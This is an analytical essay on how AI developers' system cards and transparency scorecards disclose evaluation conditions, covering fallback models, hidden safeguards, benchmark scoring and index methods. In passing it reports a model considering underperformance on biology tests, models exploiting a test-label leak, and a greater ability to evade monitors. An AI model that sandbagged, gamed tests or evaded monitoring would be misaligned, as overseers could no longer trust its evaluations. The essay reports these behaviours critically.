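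On prompt injection, the summary highlights the best result so far on an outside benchmark. It also places the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, so readers can work out that it did worse than one of them. The summary also reports "some regressions" on self-harm, which Anthropic says new standing instructions on claude.ai largely fixed. Those instructions would not automatically apply when people use the model through another company's app.

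The summary's risk ratings are also hard to check. The original June summary rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone who compared the original June summary with the September one would have seen no change in the rating.

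Simula concludes that these problems are industry-wide and says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the analysis.

When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could check the results by repeating the tests, however well the card documented them, because Anthropic had shut down the two models for everyone. It did so to comply with a US government emergency order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic later restored access.

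### When another model gives the answer

Even while Fable 5 was available, testers had trouble measuring it. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers flag, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason unless they opt in to the same fallback. Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

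Suppose the classifiers block a share r of a test's questions. Fable answers the rest with accuracy a, and Opus would answer the blocked ones with accuracy b. A tester can then report any of three scores:

- the product with fallback, (1 − r)a + rb
- the product with refusals counted as failures, (1 − r)a
- Fable's own answers only, a

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from several testing groups, which made different choices.

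| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals counted as failures | Fable's own answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (Vals AI's overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (Vals AI) | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | 64.9 | – | – |

The choice hardly affected Vals AI's overall score, but on GPQA Diamond it moved Fable from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same run, readers can use them to estimate how well Fable did by itself. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right, so Fable refused at least 37.6% of the test. It refused at most 44.4%, because it got 55.6% of all the questions right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.56 ÷ 62.38) and 100%, and readers could calculate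 the exact figure if they knew the exact share of refusals.

The results for Agents' Last Exam are harder to reconcile. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. If Opus took over on 35% of the tasks, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%, but the reported rate is 22.0%. To get 22.0%, Opus would have to have taken over on only about 15% of the tasks. The evaluators may have counted some refused tasks differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored one or two points higher than Fable, depending on which combined rate is used.

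A score for Fable's own answers is useful for comparing models on ordinary work, but it leaves out most questions on biology and hacking, the subjects that matter most for misuse. Outsiders would have needed Mythos 5 to measure what the underlying model can do in those subjects, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The score for the product with fallback is more useful to customers, but Anthropic can change it at any time by adjusting the classifiers.

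How often the fallback happened depended on the questions. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis saw Opus take over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, compared with 35% refusals on Agents' Last Exam and nearly 100% on Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible, because biology questions are far less common in typical customer use than in science benchmarks. But a reader who applied the 5% figure to a science benchmark would greatly underestimate how often the safeguards trigger.

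Anthropic's own accounts of the cybersecurity results also look contradictory unless the reader knows how the safeguards were set. In the launch announcement, the company said that its classifiers kept Fable from making "any progress" on a set of hacking tasks. In the card, it said that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anthropic had set Fable to refuse flagged requests in the first tests, whereas Opus 4.8 answered those requests in the second. Anthropic disclosed both settings and added that the first tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

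The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, did not run its main test on Fable. Anthropic requires all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation declined to expose its private questions on those terms. Its concern was reasonable, since a private test loses much of its value if the questions leak. Anthropic says it does not use the stored data to train new models, but the foundation would have had to take that on trust.

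### The safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released the card on 9 June 2026, it also described a safeguard designed to be invisible. It covered work on building frontier language models, such as designing training systems or specialised chips, because Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might not take the same precautions. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, preserves the original wording.

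An evaluator can count refusals and find fallbacks in a log, but could not have identified the answers that this safeguard had weakened. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations (WinBuzzer, 2026). If Fable scored badly on a test of AI research, the cause could have been the model or the safeguard, and repeating the test would probably have triggered the safeguard again. Even a safeguard that affects 0.03% of all traffic could affect most of a test that consists entirely of the work it targets.

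Anthropic changed course within 48 hours, announcing that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributes the strength of the reaction partly to Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first.

Anthropic had a real reason for hiding the safeguard. If users can see when a classifier triggers, they can keep rewording a request until it passes. A visible classifier therefore has to block more broadly, which causes more false alarms. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would have this effect while it improved the classifiers.

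Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but considers the hidden version much worse. He argues that only a tiny share of requests would have triggered it, but far more users would have suspected sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. He would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this kind of work altogether. The visible version is clearly better at least for testing, because an evaluator can count false alarms and report scores with and without them.

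The episode also shows a limit of disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence, purpose and methods, but an evaluator could not have told from this which results the safeguard had affected.

The change to the safeguard is also hard to follow from the documents alone. When Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, it replaced the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about how the earlier version affected the model's alignment. It listed both changes at the front, but readers who want the original wording need an old copy or a review that quotes it. Simula's summary came out after the reversal but still describes the hidden version and doesn't mention the change.

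### Tasks, runs, versions and tests left out

Readers can look for missing details about a test that a developer reports, but exclusions are harder to notice because the developer may leave no sign of what it removed.

Dropped tasks are the easiest to spot if the benchmark is public and its size is known. Outsiders could see that Anthropic ran four of the seven RE-Bench tasks and Google ran five. Google explained why it left two out. If the benchmark is private, readers have to trust the developer's count of the tasks.

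Developers can also restrict what a model may look up during a test. Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, with web search and published its blocklist in an appendix to the Fable 5 card. The list presumably blocks pages containing the answers. Publishing it lets other testers apply the same restriction.

Leaving out failed runs can change a result considerably, as Starace's GAIA tests showed. To judge the effect, readers need to know how many runs the developer started. Anthropic's earlier chart of "non-failing trials" on RE-Bench did not let readers calculate the score with the failures included.

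A card can also describe a test differently from how it was run. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic described a change it had made to the grading of BenchCAD, one of the tests of visual ability. On 25 June, 16 days after the release, it corrected the passage because the published scores came from runs without that change. Anyone who had followed the original description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic. Readers could not have found this mistake from the card, and they learned of it only because Anthropic reported it.

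Differences between the tested and final versions matter most in the section on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of the model for expert red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests on novel weapons, where it did not expect refusals to lower the scores. Anthropic calls the earlier version "representative" in one part of the card, but acknowledges in a footnote that it never directly compared this version with the final model. It expects their risk-relevant abilities to be "broadly similar".

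That expectation may well be right, and disclosing the lack of a comparison is better than staying silent. But there was a specific reason to check, because helpful-only versions of earlier Claude models had scored lower than the final versions on a long virology task. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Comparing the two versions on even one of the automated tests would have given readers some evidence for that judgement.

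Omissions are hardest to detect when a whole test is missing. One way to find them is to compare a card with earlier cards, which is how Simula noticed the missing contamination details. Sometimes the developer explains a change. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic said it no longer relies on its automated tests of AI research to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It still reported the results so that readers could follow the trend. It also warned that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the safeguards required for crossing it are in place.

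Comparing different developers' cards is less useful. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to make the cards from several releases in early September easier to compare. They note that companies often test different things, and that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. So if a test appears in only one company's card, the other company may never have run it.

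Neither method can reveal a test that a developer ran once and never mentioned. Leaving out such tests could bias results even if every published score were accurate. Suppose a developer runs the same test five times, the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer publishes only the lowest. On average, that score will be nearly 5 points below the true one. There is no evidence that any of these companies has done this, but a reader of a card could not rule it out. A developer could rule it out by publishing its test plan in advance. *Evaluation Cards*, the format that Reuel and colleagues designed, has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their data.

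### What thousands of public results lack

Reuel and colleagues did not read system cards one at a time. They combined existing databases of test results, benchmark descriptions and model details, and had software check which fields were empty. Their data covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the body of the paper 101,955.)

For an ordinary test, Reuel and colleagues counted a result as reproducible in principle if it came with the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For agent tests, they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. This is a modest standard, but 96.5% of cases failed to meet it. The output limit was missing in 95.6% of all cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits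 on the run were always missing.

Developers reported fewer of the basic test settings than independent testers did. The data included results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

However, a developer may have published information that is missing from a database. Google stated in its Gemini card how many attempts it used on ordinary benchmarks, but a database that copied only the scores would omit this. The zero for developers may partly reflect how their results got into the database. It shows that someone who relies on these public collections will not find the settings there, not that the developers never published them.

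A similar problem affects another headline figure, the median completeness of 10.7% for benchmark documentation. The full format has 28 fields, so the typical benchmark had only three filled. But Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark was probably among the two-thirds without one. Some of those benchmarks may have thorough papers that the software had not yet processed.

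The data also shows that results are rarely checked. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party was usually an outsider, such as a public leaderboard, rather than the developer. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

Such a difference can arise without anyone making a mistake. Reuel and colleagues used the same 5% limit for every test and did not allow for random variation. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two honest testers will get scores more than 5 points apart over 40% of the time. Different scaffolds or settings could explain other gaps, but so many settings are unreported that readers often cannot tell which explanation applies.

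The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, now asks developers to supply details beyond the original two settings, including the reasoning budget, the scaffold and its version, the exact test set and the number of attempts. These details would help most with agent tests, where the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But a public collection can include only published tests, so it has no record of the private tests of dangerous capabilities that a developer runs and never reports.

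## What do company scorecards show about change over time?

Most of the audits described so far examined a set of documents once, so they cannot show whether reporting is getting better or worse. Company scorecards, by contrast, come out in repeated editions. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies on their openness since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices. In both, most companies scored lower in the latest edition than in the one before. These lower scores are weak evidence that companies now disclose less about how they run their tests, because Stanford replaced most of its questions in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute does not grade disclosure of test conditions separately.

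### How Stanford scores a company

The Stanford index covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what they disclose, with one point for each "yes". In the latest edition, 34 indicators are about what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 are about how people use it afterwards.

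*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its scores and invited corrections or further disclosures. This stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Only five points separate Anthropic from Google in the final results, so the effort a company puts into its response can easily change its rank.

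IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. The company wrote its own report for the researchers, and nearly all its answers follow the format of the examples they supplied. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the results.

### The indicators on evaluation

A company's total score is a weak measure of its system cards because most of the points concern other subjects. The indicators that deal directly with testing are more informative.

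| What the company must disclose | Companies that did (of 13) | Comparable with 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, by release | 12 | Possibly |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 2 | No, stricter rule |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 | No, new |
| Results of risk tests, by release | 4 | No, merged from several indicators |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 1 | No, stricter rule |
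| Outside groups that tested the model before release | 2 (inferred) | No, new |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 | No, new |
| Results on whether safeguards added in training work | 3 | Possibly |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 0 | No, stricter rule |

Nearly every company published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. The reproducibility indicators are the index's closest measure of evaluation conditions, because test code normally shows the scaffold, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. No indicator covers any of these specifically, so a company that described its scaffold and attempts in full but kept its code private would get no credit for that description under the reproducibility indicators.

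Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results by the time of release. Google was not among them, having opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before publishing a card. Only IBM made its risk tests reproducible, but its answer also shows the limits of a yes-or-no score. The passage Wan and colleagues quote gives seven risk scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, for Granite 3.0, but they were scoring IBM's flagship, Granite 3.3.

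The "2" for testing before release does not appear in the paper, but it follows from other figures. The companies earned 21 points on the five risk indicators, 19 of them on the other four. Judging by the individual scores, the two points seem to have gone to IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. That is odd, because OpenAI's card for o3, the model scored here, describes early access for the US and UK government institutes. The full scoring rule may require more than the testers' names.

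No company met the indicator on overlap between training and test data. Some companies, including Anthropic, discuss this contamination in their system cards, but that was not enough to earn the point.

At most two of the nine indicators look comparable with earlier editions. Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and they describe no change to the two that cover capability results and whether safeguards work. Almost every company already meets the first, so it is of little use for measuring progress. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, reported very little progress on the second between the first two editions, and in 2025 only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met it. This suggests that disclosure about safeguards has stayed poor, but it is too little evidence to establish a trend in how companies report their tests.

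### Why 37, 58 and 41 are not a trend

The average total was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Taken at face value, these averages show that companies became much more open within seven months and then lost most of the gain. The scores of the nine companies in both of the last two editions are more varied.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
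| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

The 2024 rise is real in the sense that the 100 indicators and the standard for earning a point were the same as in 2023. But the researchers searched the internet for information in 2023, and in 2024 they asked companies to write reports answering each indicator. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators in these reports. If all of it earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, four points above 2023.

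These disclosures were useful, and the public can now read them. But a company could gain many points by making them without changing its system cards.

The 2025 fall has several causes, and the largest is the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out after the 2024 edition had averaged about 63 points, while the four that Stanford scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in the table, which were scored in both years, fell from 55 to 49, a drop of about 6 points compared with 17 overall.

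Even those 6 points do not measure a change in behaviour, because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new and another 36 were modified, split or merged. Some became harder to meet. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

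The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote six of the 13 companies' reports themselves, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Those six companies averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own.

Part of that gap exists because outsiders cannot find information that a company has never published. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as a change log or open model weights, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, so both explanations probably play a role. This matters for Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.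 Anthropic still responded at length to its draft scores, so its 5-point fall may reflect the new indicators more than the new procedure.

Specific disclosures that disappeared are better evidence of decline than the averages. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. OpenAI's GPT-4 card described in some detail how the company enforces its usage policies, but its o3 card covered this much more briefly. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These are real losses, but none of the examples from Wan and colleagues concerns how a company ran a test.

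### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement instead of a points checklist. Its staff collect public documents, news reports and answers to a company survey, and sort them into evidence sheets by company and indicator. Independent experts then read the sheets and give each company a letter grade for a whole domain, such as safety frameworks or risk assessment. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, and had seven reviewers.

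The risk assessment domain has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- elicitation in those tests
- human uplift trials
- independent review of the company's own tests
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report safety flaws

The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a grade mainly on human trials and another mainly on outside testing. This lets experts concentrate on what they think matters most and avoids the false precision of awarding a point for every item. But the institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell which indicators most influenced a result or how much the reviewers disagreed.

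The table compares risk assessment grades from the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard and lists the model assessed each time.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | C+ (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | B (GPT-5) | C+ (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | C+ (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | D (Llama 4) | D+ (Muse Spark) |
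| xAI | D (Grok 4) | D- (Grok 4.1) |
| Z.ai | D+ (GLM-4.6) | F (GLM 5) |
| DeepSeek | D (R1) | F (V4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (Qwen3-Max) | F (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| Mistral | – | F (Mistral Large 3) |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six got a lower grade, Google DeepMind's stayed the same and Meta's rose. Both editions used the same six indicators, so this comparison is cleaner than Stanford's. However, two of the eight Winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined, and on such a small panel a stricter or more lenient reviewer can noticeably shift an average.

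Something other than disclosure seems to have contributed to the lower grades for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which both fell from D to F between the Winter and Summer editions. In both editions, the Future of Life Institute's sheet on dangerous-capability tests listed no relevant disclosures by either company. The reviewers may have relied on the other five indicators, or they may have judged the same lack of disclosure more harshly because the models are now more capable. The second would be a sensible reason to lower a safety grade, but it would not mean that the companies disclosed less.

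Letter grades also hide some small differences and exaggerate others. OpenAI's overall score, averaged over all six domains, fell from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale where an A is 4.0. The summary table shows this as a drop from C+ to C, although the institute still calls it a C+ elsewhere in the same document. The three leading companies all have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads in that domain.

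### What the sheets record about elicitation

One of the six risk assessment indicators, how clearly a company explains its elicitation, deals directly with evaluation conditions. The Future of Life Institute links this indicator to the EU code of practice, which requires companies to elicit their models at least as well as the state of the art. The Summer 2026 sheet records the following.

| Company | Elicitation details recorded |
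|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extended thinking in most tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons; 10 trials per challenge on one hacking benchmark; scaffolds with biology and search tools; helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | 12 attempts counted out of 16 runs on hacking challenges; 4 attempts on a protein task; scaffolds with security tools; versions with fewer refusals for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | A mode with more reasoning; from an earlier model's report, scaffolds with command-line tools and prompts over several turns |
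| Meta | From 1 to 30 attempts on a hacking benchmark, with up to 100 answers submitted per challenge; scaffolds and tools; ways of handling long tasks; helpful-only versions |
| xAI | Versions with safeguards removed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Nothing |

The companies differ more clearly in the test conditions they disclosed than in their grades. Four described their scaffolds and tools for at least some tests, and three of those four also gave the number of attempts. xAI disclosed one kind of condition, and the other four companies disclosed none.

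The sheet's entries still need to be checked against the original cards. Most of its entries for Google come from the Gemini 3 Pro report, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers there. That report gives the details, but Google may not have used exactly the same settings for the newer model. Information outside the card would earn no credit under the STREAM checklist.

Anthropic's entry has a different problem, which is that it inconsistently describes how Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was scored. The elicitation sheet describes the result as pass@1 with 10 trials per challenge. The dangerous capabilities sheet lists it as pass@10, but then gives a pass@1 score of 96%. Ten trials can be used to estimate either measure, so a reviewer relying on the sheets could easily misunderstand how many chances the model had.

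The elicitation indicator has no grade of its own. If a reviewer weighted all six indicators equally, a company that improved its elicitation disclosure by a full letter, from C to B, would gain only about 0.17 points in its domain score. Neighbouring grades, such as C and C+, are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so the improvement might not change the letter grade. A small decline on another indicator could also cancel it out. Reviewers decide how to weight the indicators, so some may have given this indicator almost no weight.

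The written comments do not fill this gap. Reviewers criticised xAI for "weak elicitation", and the institute credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in tests of AI research ability and scheming. Both remarks concern the quality of the elicitation, but the indicator is about how clearly the companies explained what they did.

Comparing the evidence sheets is more informative than comparing the grades. For Llama 4, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta had tested for help with chemical and biological weapons but disclosed neither the scope nor the methods. For Muse Spark, it recorded the scaffolds, tools, model versions and numbers of attempts listed above. Meta's disclosure clearly improved, yet its grade rose only from D to D+. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell from B to C+, but the sheets show no comparable loss of detail.

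This method is also limited because the sheets are summaries, so a detail missing from a sheet may still appear in the company's document. For instance, the Summer entry doesn't give the number of attempts for Google's own hacking tests. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card had the same important gap, but readers would need to check the underlying report to know whether it remains. The institute also has to assume that companies' published statements are true.

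### A scorecard that language models fill in

Stanford's 2025 edition took a team of researchers a year. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored 50 models for less than $3 in total by automating the whole process. For each topic on their list, a program searches the web for documentation. Three language models then read what it found and label the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. Each topic gets the majority label, and a weighted sum of these labels gives the scored model's completeness score.

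xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic came out on top, at about 80%. In Stanford's index, published the same month, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place. Some of this difference may reflect newer documents. Stanford scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, which has a model card on refusals, deception and dangerous knowledge. They also counted how fully companies cover a list of mostly safety-related and technical topics, whereas Stanford gives a third of its points to the resources used to build the model.

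The weights are a second source of differences. Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 topics, but their table lists 36. They argue that their weights draw attention to safety gaps that an unweighted score would miss. They don't publish an unweighted ranking, but readers can easily work out how much each section would count if every topic had equal weight.

| Section | Topics | Weight used | Weight if all topics counted equally |
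|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25% | 25% |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20% | 14% |
| Model details | 9 | 15% | 25% |
| Model data | 3 | 15% | 8% |
| Intended use | 3 | 10% | 8% |
| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6% | 8% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 3 | 5% | 8% |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4% | 3% |

The weights favour safety less than the description suggests. The safety evaluation section counts for 25% of the score with or without them. A company that covered everything except safety evaluation and critical risk would score 55% with the weights and 61% without them.

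The weights can still reverse a ranking. Suppose one company describes everything except its training data and how it processed them, which together carry 13% of the weight, so it scores 87%. Another company leaves out only five minor details, such as the release date and links to papers, which together carry 4%, so it scores 96% and ranks first. With equal weights, the first company would rank higher, with 94% to the second's 86%. The weighted ranking is more sensible here, but it depends on a judgement about what matters.

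The weights also affect which gaps look most serious. Mamirov and colleagues rank topics by the total points lost across all 50 models, and deceptive behaviour comes first, with 148 lost out of a possible 200 (four per model). Red-teaming results carry only one point per model, so even if developers had disclosed none for any model, the topic would have lost only 50 points and ranked far below deceptive behaviour.

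The labels raise further doubts. Mamirov and colleagues do not state how many points a topic earns when a company only mentions it. A company that covers 60% of the weighted topics in detail and mentions the rest would score 80% if a mention earns half credit, but 60% if it earns none. They also report no comparison between the program's labels and a human reader's.

A majority vote among three models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each labels 20% of topics wrongly and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 10%, compared with 20% if they all make the same errors. Some shared errors are likely because all three read the same search results. When the search misses a document, none of them can take it into account.

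Wan and colleagues tested a similar tool against human researchers while preparing their 2025 edition. For the average company, their AI agent missed information that people had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed everything it retrieved. Automated search is evidently useful, but errors of this size could easily change the order of several companies that score around 80%.

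For evaluation conditions, the choice of topics is a bigger problem than the weights or the labels. The list includes cyber risk, deception and red teaming, but omits scaffolds, numbers of attempts and exclusions. Adding these topics would cost almost nothing, since the program runs for less than six cents per model. Mamirov and colleagues have published results for only one point in time, but they plan to follow documents from one model version to the next. Running the same list on old and new cards would avoid the changes in questions that make Stanford's averages hard to compare.

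## Did longer reports disclose more, and did the commitments cause it?

System cards have become much longer since 2024, mainly because developers now cover more subjects. Their accounts of individual tests have not improved at the same rate. OpenAI, for example, has reported results on one biology test since at least January 2025, and has since added some test conditions, dropped others and never stated the number of runs. The voluntary commitments may have encouraged longer cards, but the existing data can't show whether they did, because too much else changed in the same years.

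### How long the cards are

Reported page counts are 319 for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The table also lists other documents from the same companies and from Meta.

| Developer | Earlier documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (May 2025): about 120 pages | Fable 5 (June 2026): 319; Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): 200-odd |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 2026): just over 40 | GPT-5.6 (July 2026): 77; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): more than 70 |
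| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (first card, April 2025): 6 | Gemini 3 (November 2025): 26 |
| Meta | Llama 3 (July 2024): more than 90; Llama 4 (April 2025): no technical report | Muse models (2026): cards again |

Reports have not grown steadily longer. Anthropic's September card is roughly a hundred pages shorter than the one it published in June. Meta's Llama 3 document was a research paper, mostly about how the company built the model, so its length is a poor measure of how much it covers safety testing.

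Page counts are also becoming harder to interpret, because OpenAI now publishes its cards on the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a set of linked pages, one for each topic, with a PDF alongside. Web versions can also grow after release. In the month after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added one appendix about two smaller models and another about a line of always-on agents. It updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after release to say more about safeguards for software developers.

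Publication dates can also be wrong. OpenAI's website dates the o3 card 1 March 2024, although the PDF came out in April 2025. Anyone who built a timeline from the website would place the card before the Seoul summit of May 2024 and count it as evidence of what OpenAI disclosed before making those commitments.

The contents pages show where the extra length comes from. The tests for dangerous capabilities start on page 11 of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, page 21 of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and page 71 of the PDF of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the Astra card, pages 20 to 70 cover the model's alignment and whether people can monitor its reasoning, subjects that took up about eight pages of the GPT-5.5 card. These subjects matter for safety, and OpenAI reports worrying results in them, such as a greater ability to evade monitors. But a card can gain 40 pages this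 way without telling readers any more about how the company ran its biology tests.

### More subjects, but not always more tests

The number of tests, a separate measure from report length, has both risen and fallen. The table shows how many biological and chemical tests OpenAI listed in its overview tables, excluding tests by outside groups.

| Card | Date | Tests listed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 10 |
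| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10, including 2 that OpenAI was retiring |

The biology section of the o3 card does not mention six tests that had appeared three months earlier. The card came out under a new version of OpenAI's safety framework, which may explain the omission. OpenAI was more open about gaps in its *o3-mini system card*, where it named several further biology and chemistry tests that it had run but not reported. But the card also listed a test in which experts probed the model for help with designing new weapons, and gave no result for it.

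By September 2026, OpenAI was giving better explanations for removing tests. In the Astra card, it reported two biology tests for the last time and explained why it was dropping them. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Some earlier versions of the model had worked this out from the label "single_true" in the test software. The other test scored the model's DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a model could do well by copying that program's mistakes. Readers can use these explanations to judge how far to trust the older scores, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had replaced the tests without comment.

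### One biology test over twenty months

The most useful measure for evaluation conditions is how much a developer discloses about each test. ProtocolQA is a convenient example because OpenAI has kept its description of the test almost unchanged. The test has 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, and 19 PhD scientists answered them for comparison. The table shows what the text of four cards discloses about it. This is one test from one company, so it illustrates how disclosure can change but doesn't measure how much it has changed overall.

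| Condition | o3-mini (January 2025) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Versions with and without safety training, with a score for each | Several, including a helpful-only one | Not stated | Not stated, but a second score adjusts for refusals |
| Tools | Not stated | One version had web browsing | Not stated | Not stated |
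| Elicitation | Not described for this test | General list for all tests | Shorter general list | Shorter general list |
| Number of runs | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Human comparison | 54% and 42% | 54% and 42% | 54% | 54% |
| Warning that questions may have leaked | None | Yes | None | None |

OpenAI dropped several details between o3 and GPT-5.5. Its general list of elicitation methods in the o3 card included extra training to create a helpful-only model, but the same sentence in the GPT-5.5 card mentions only scaffolds and prompts. In the o3 card, OpenAI also explained how it calculated its 95% confidence intervals and warned that they could be too narrow because they reflected differences between attempts but not all the differences between questions. The introduction to the GPT-5.5 tests has no such explanation.

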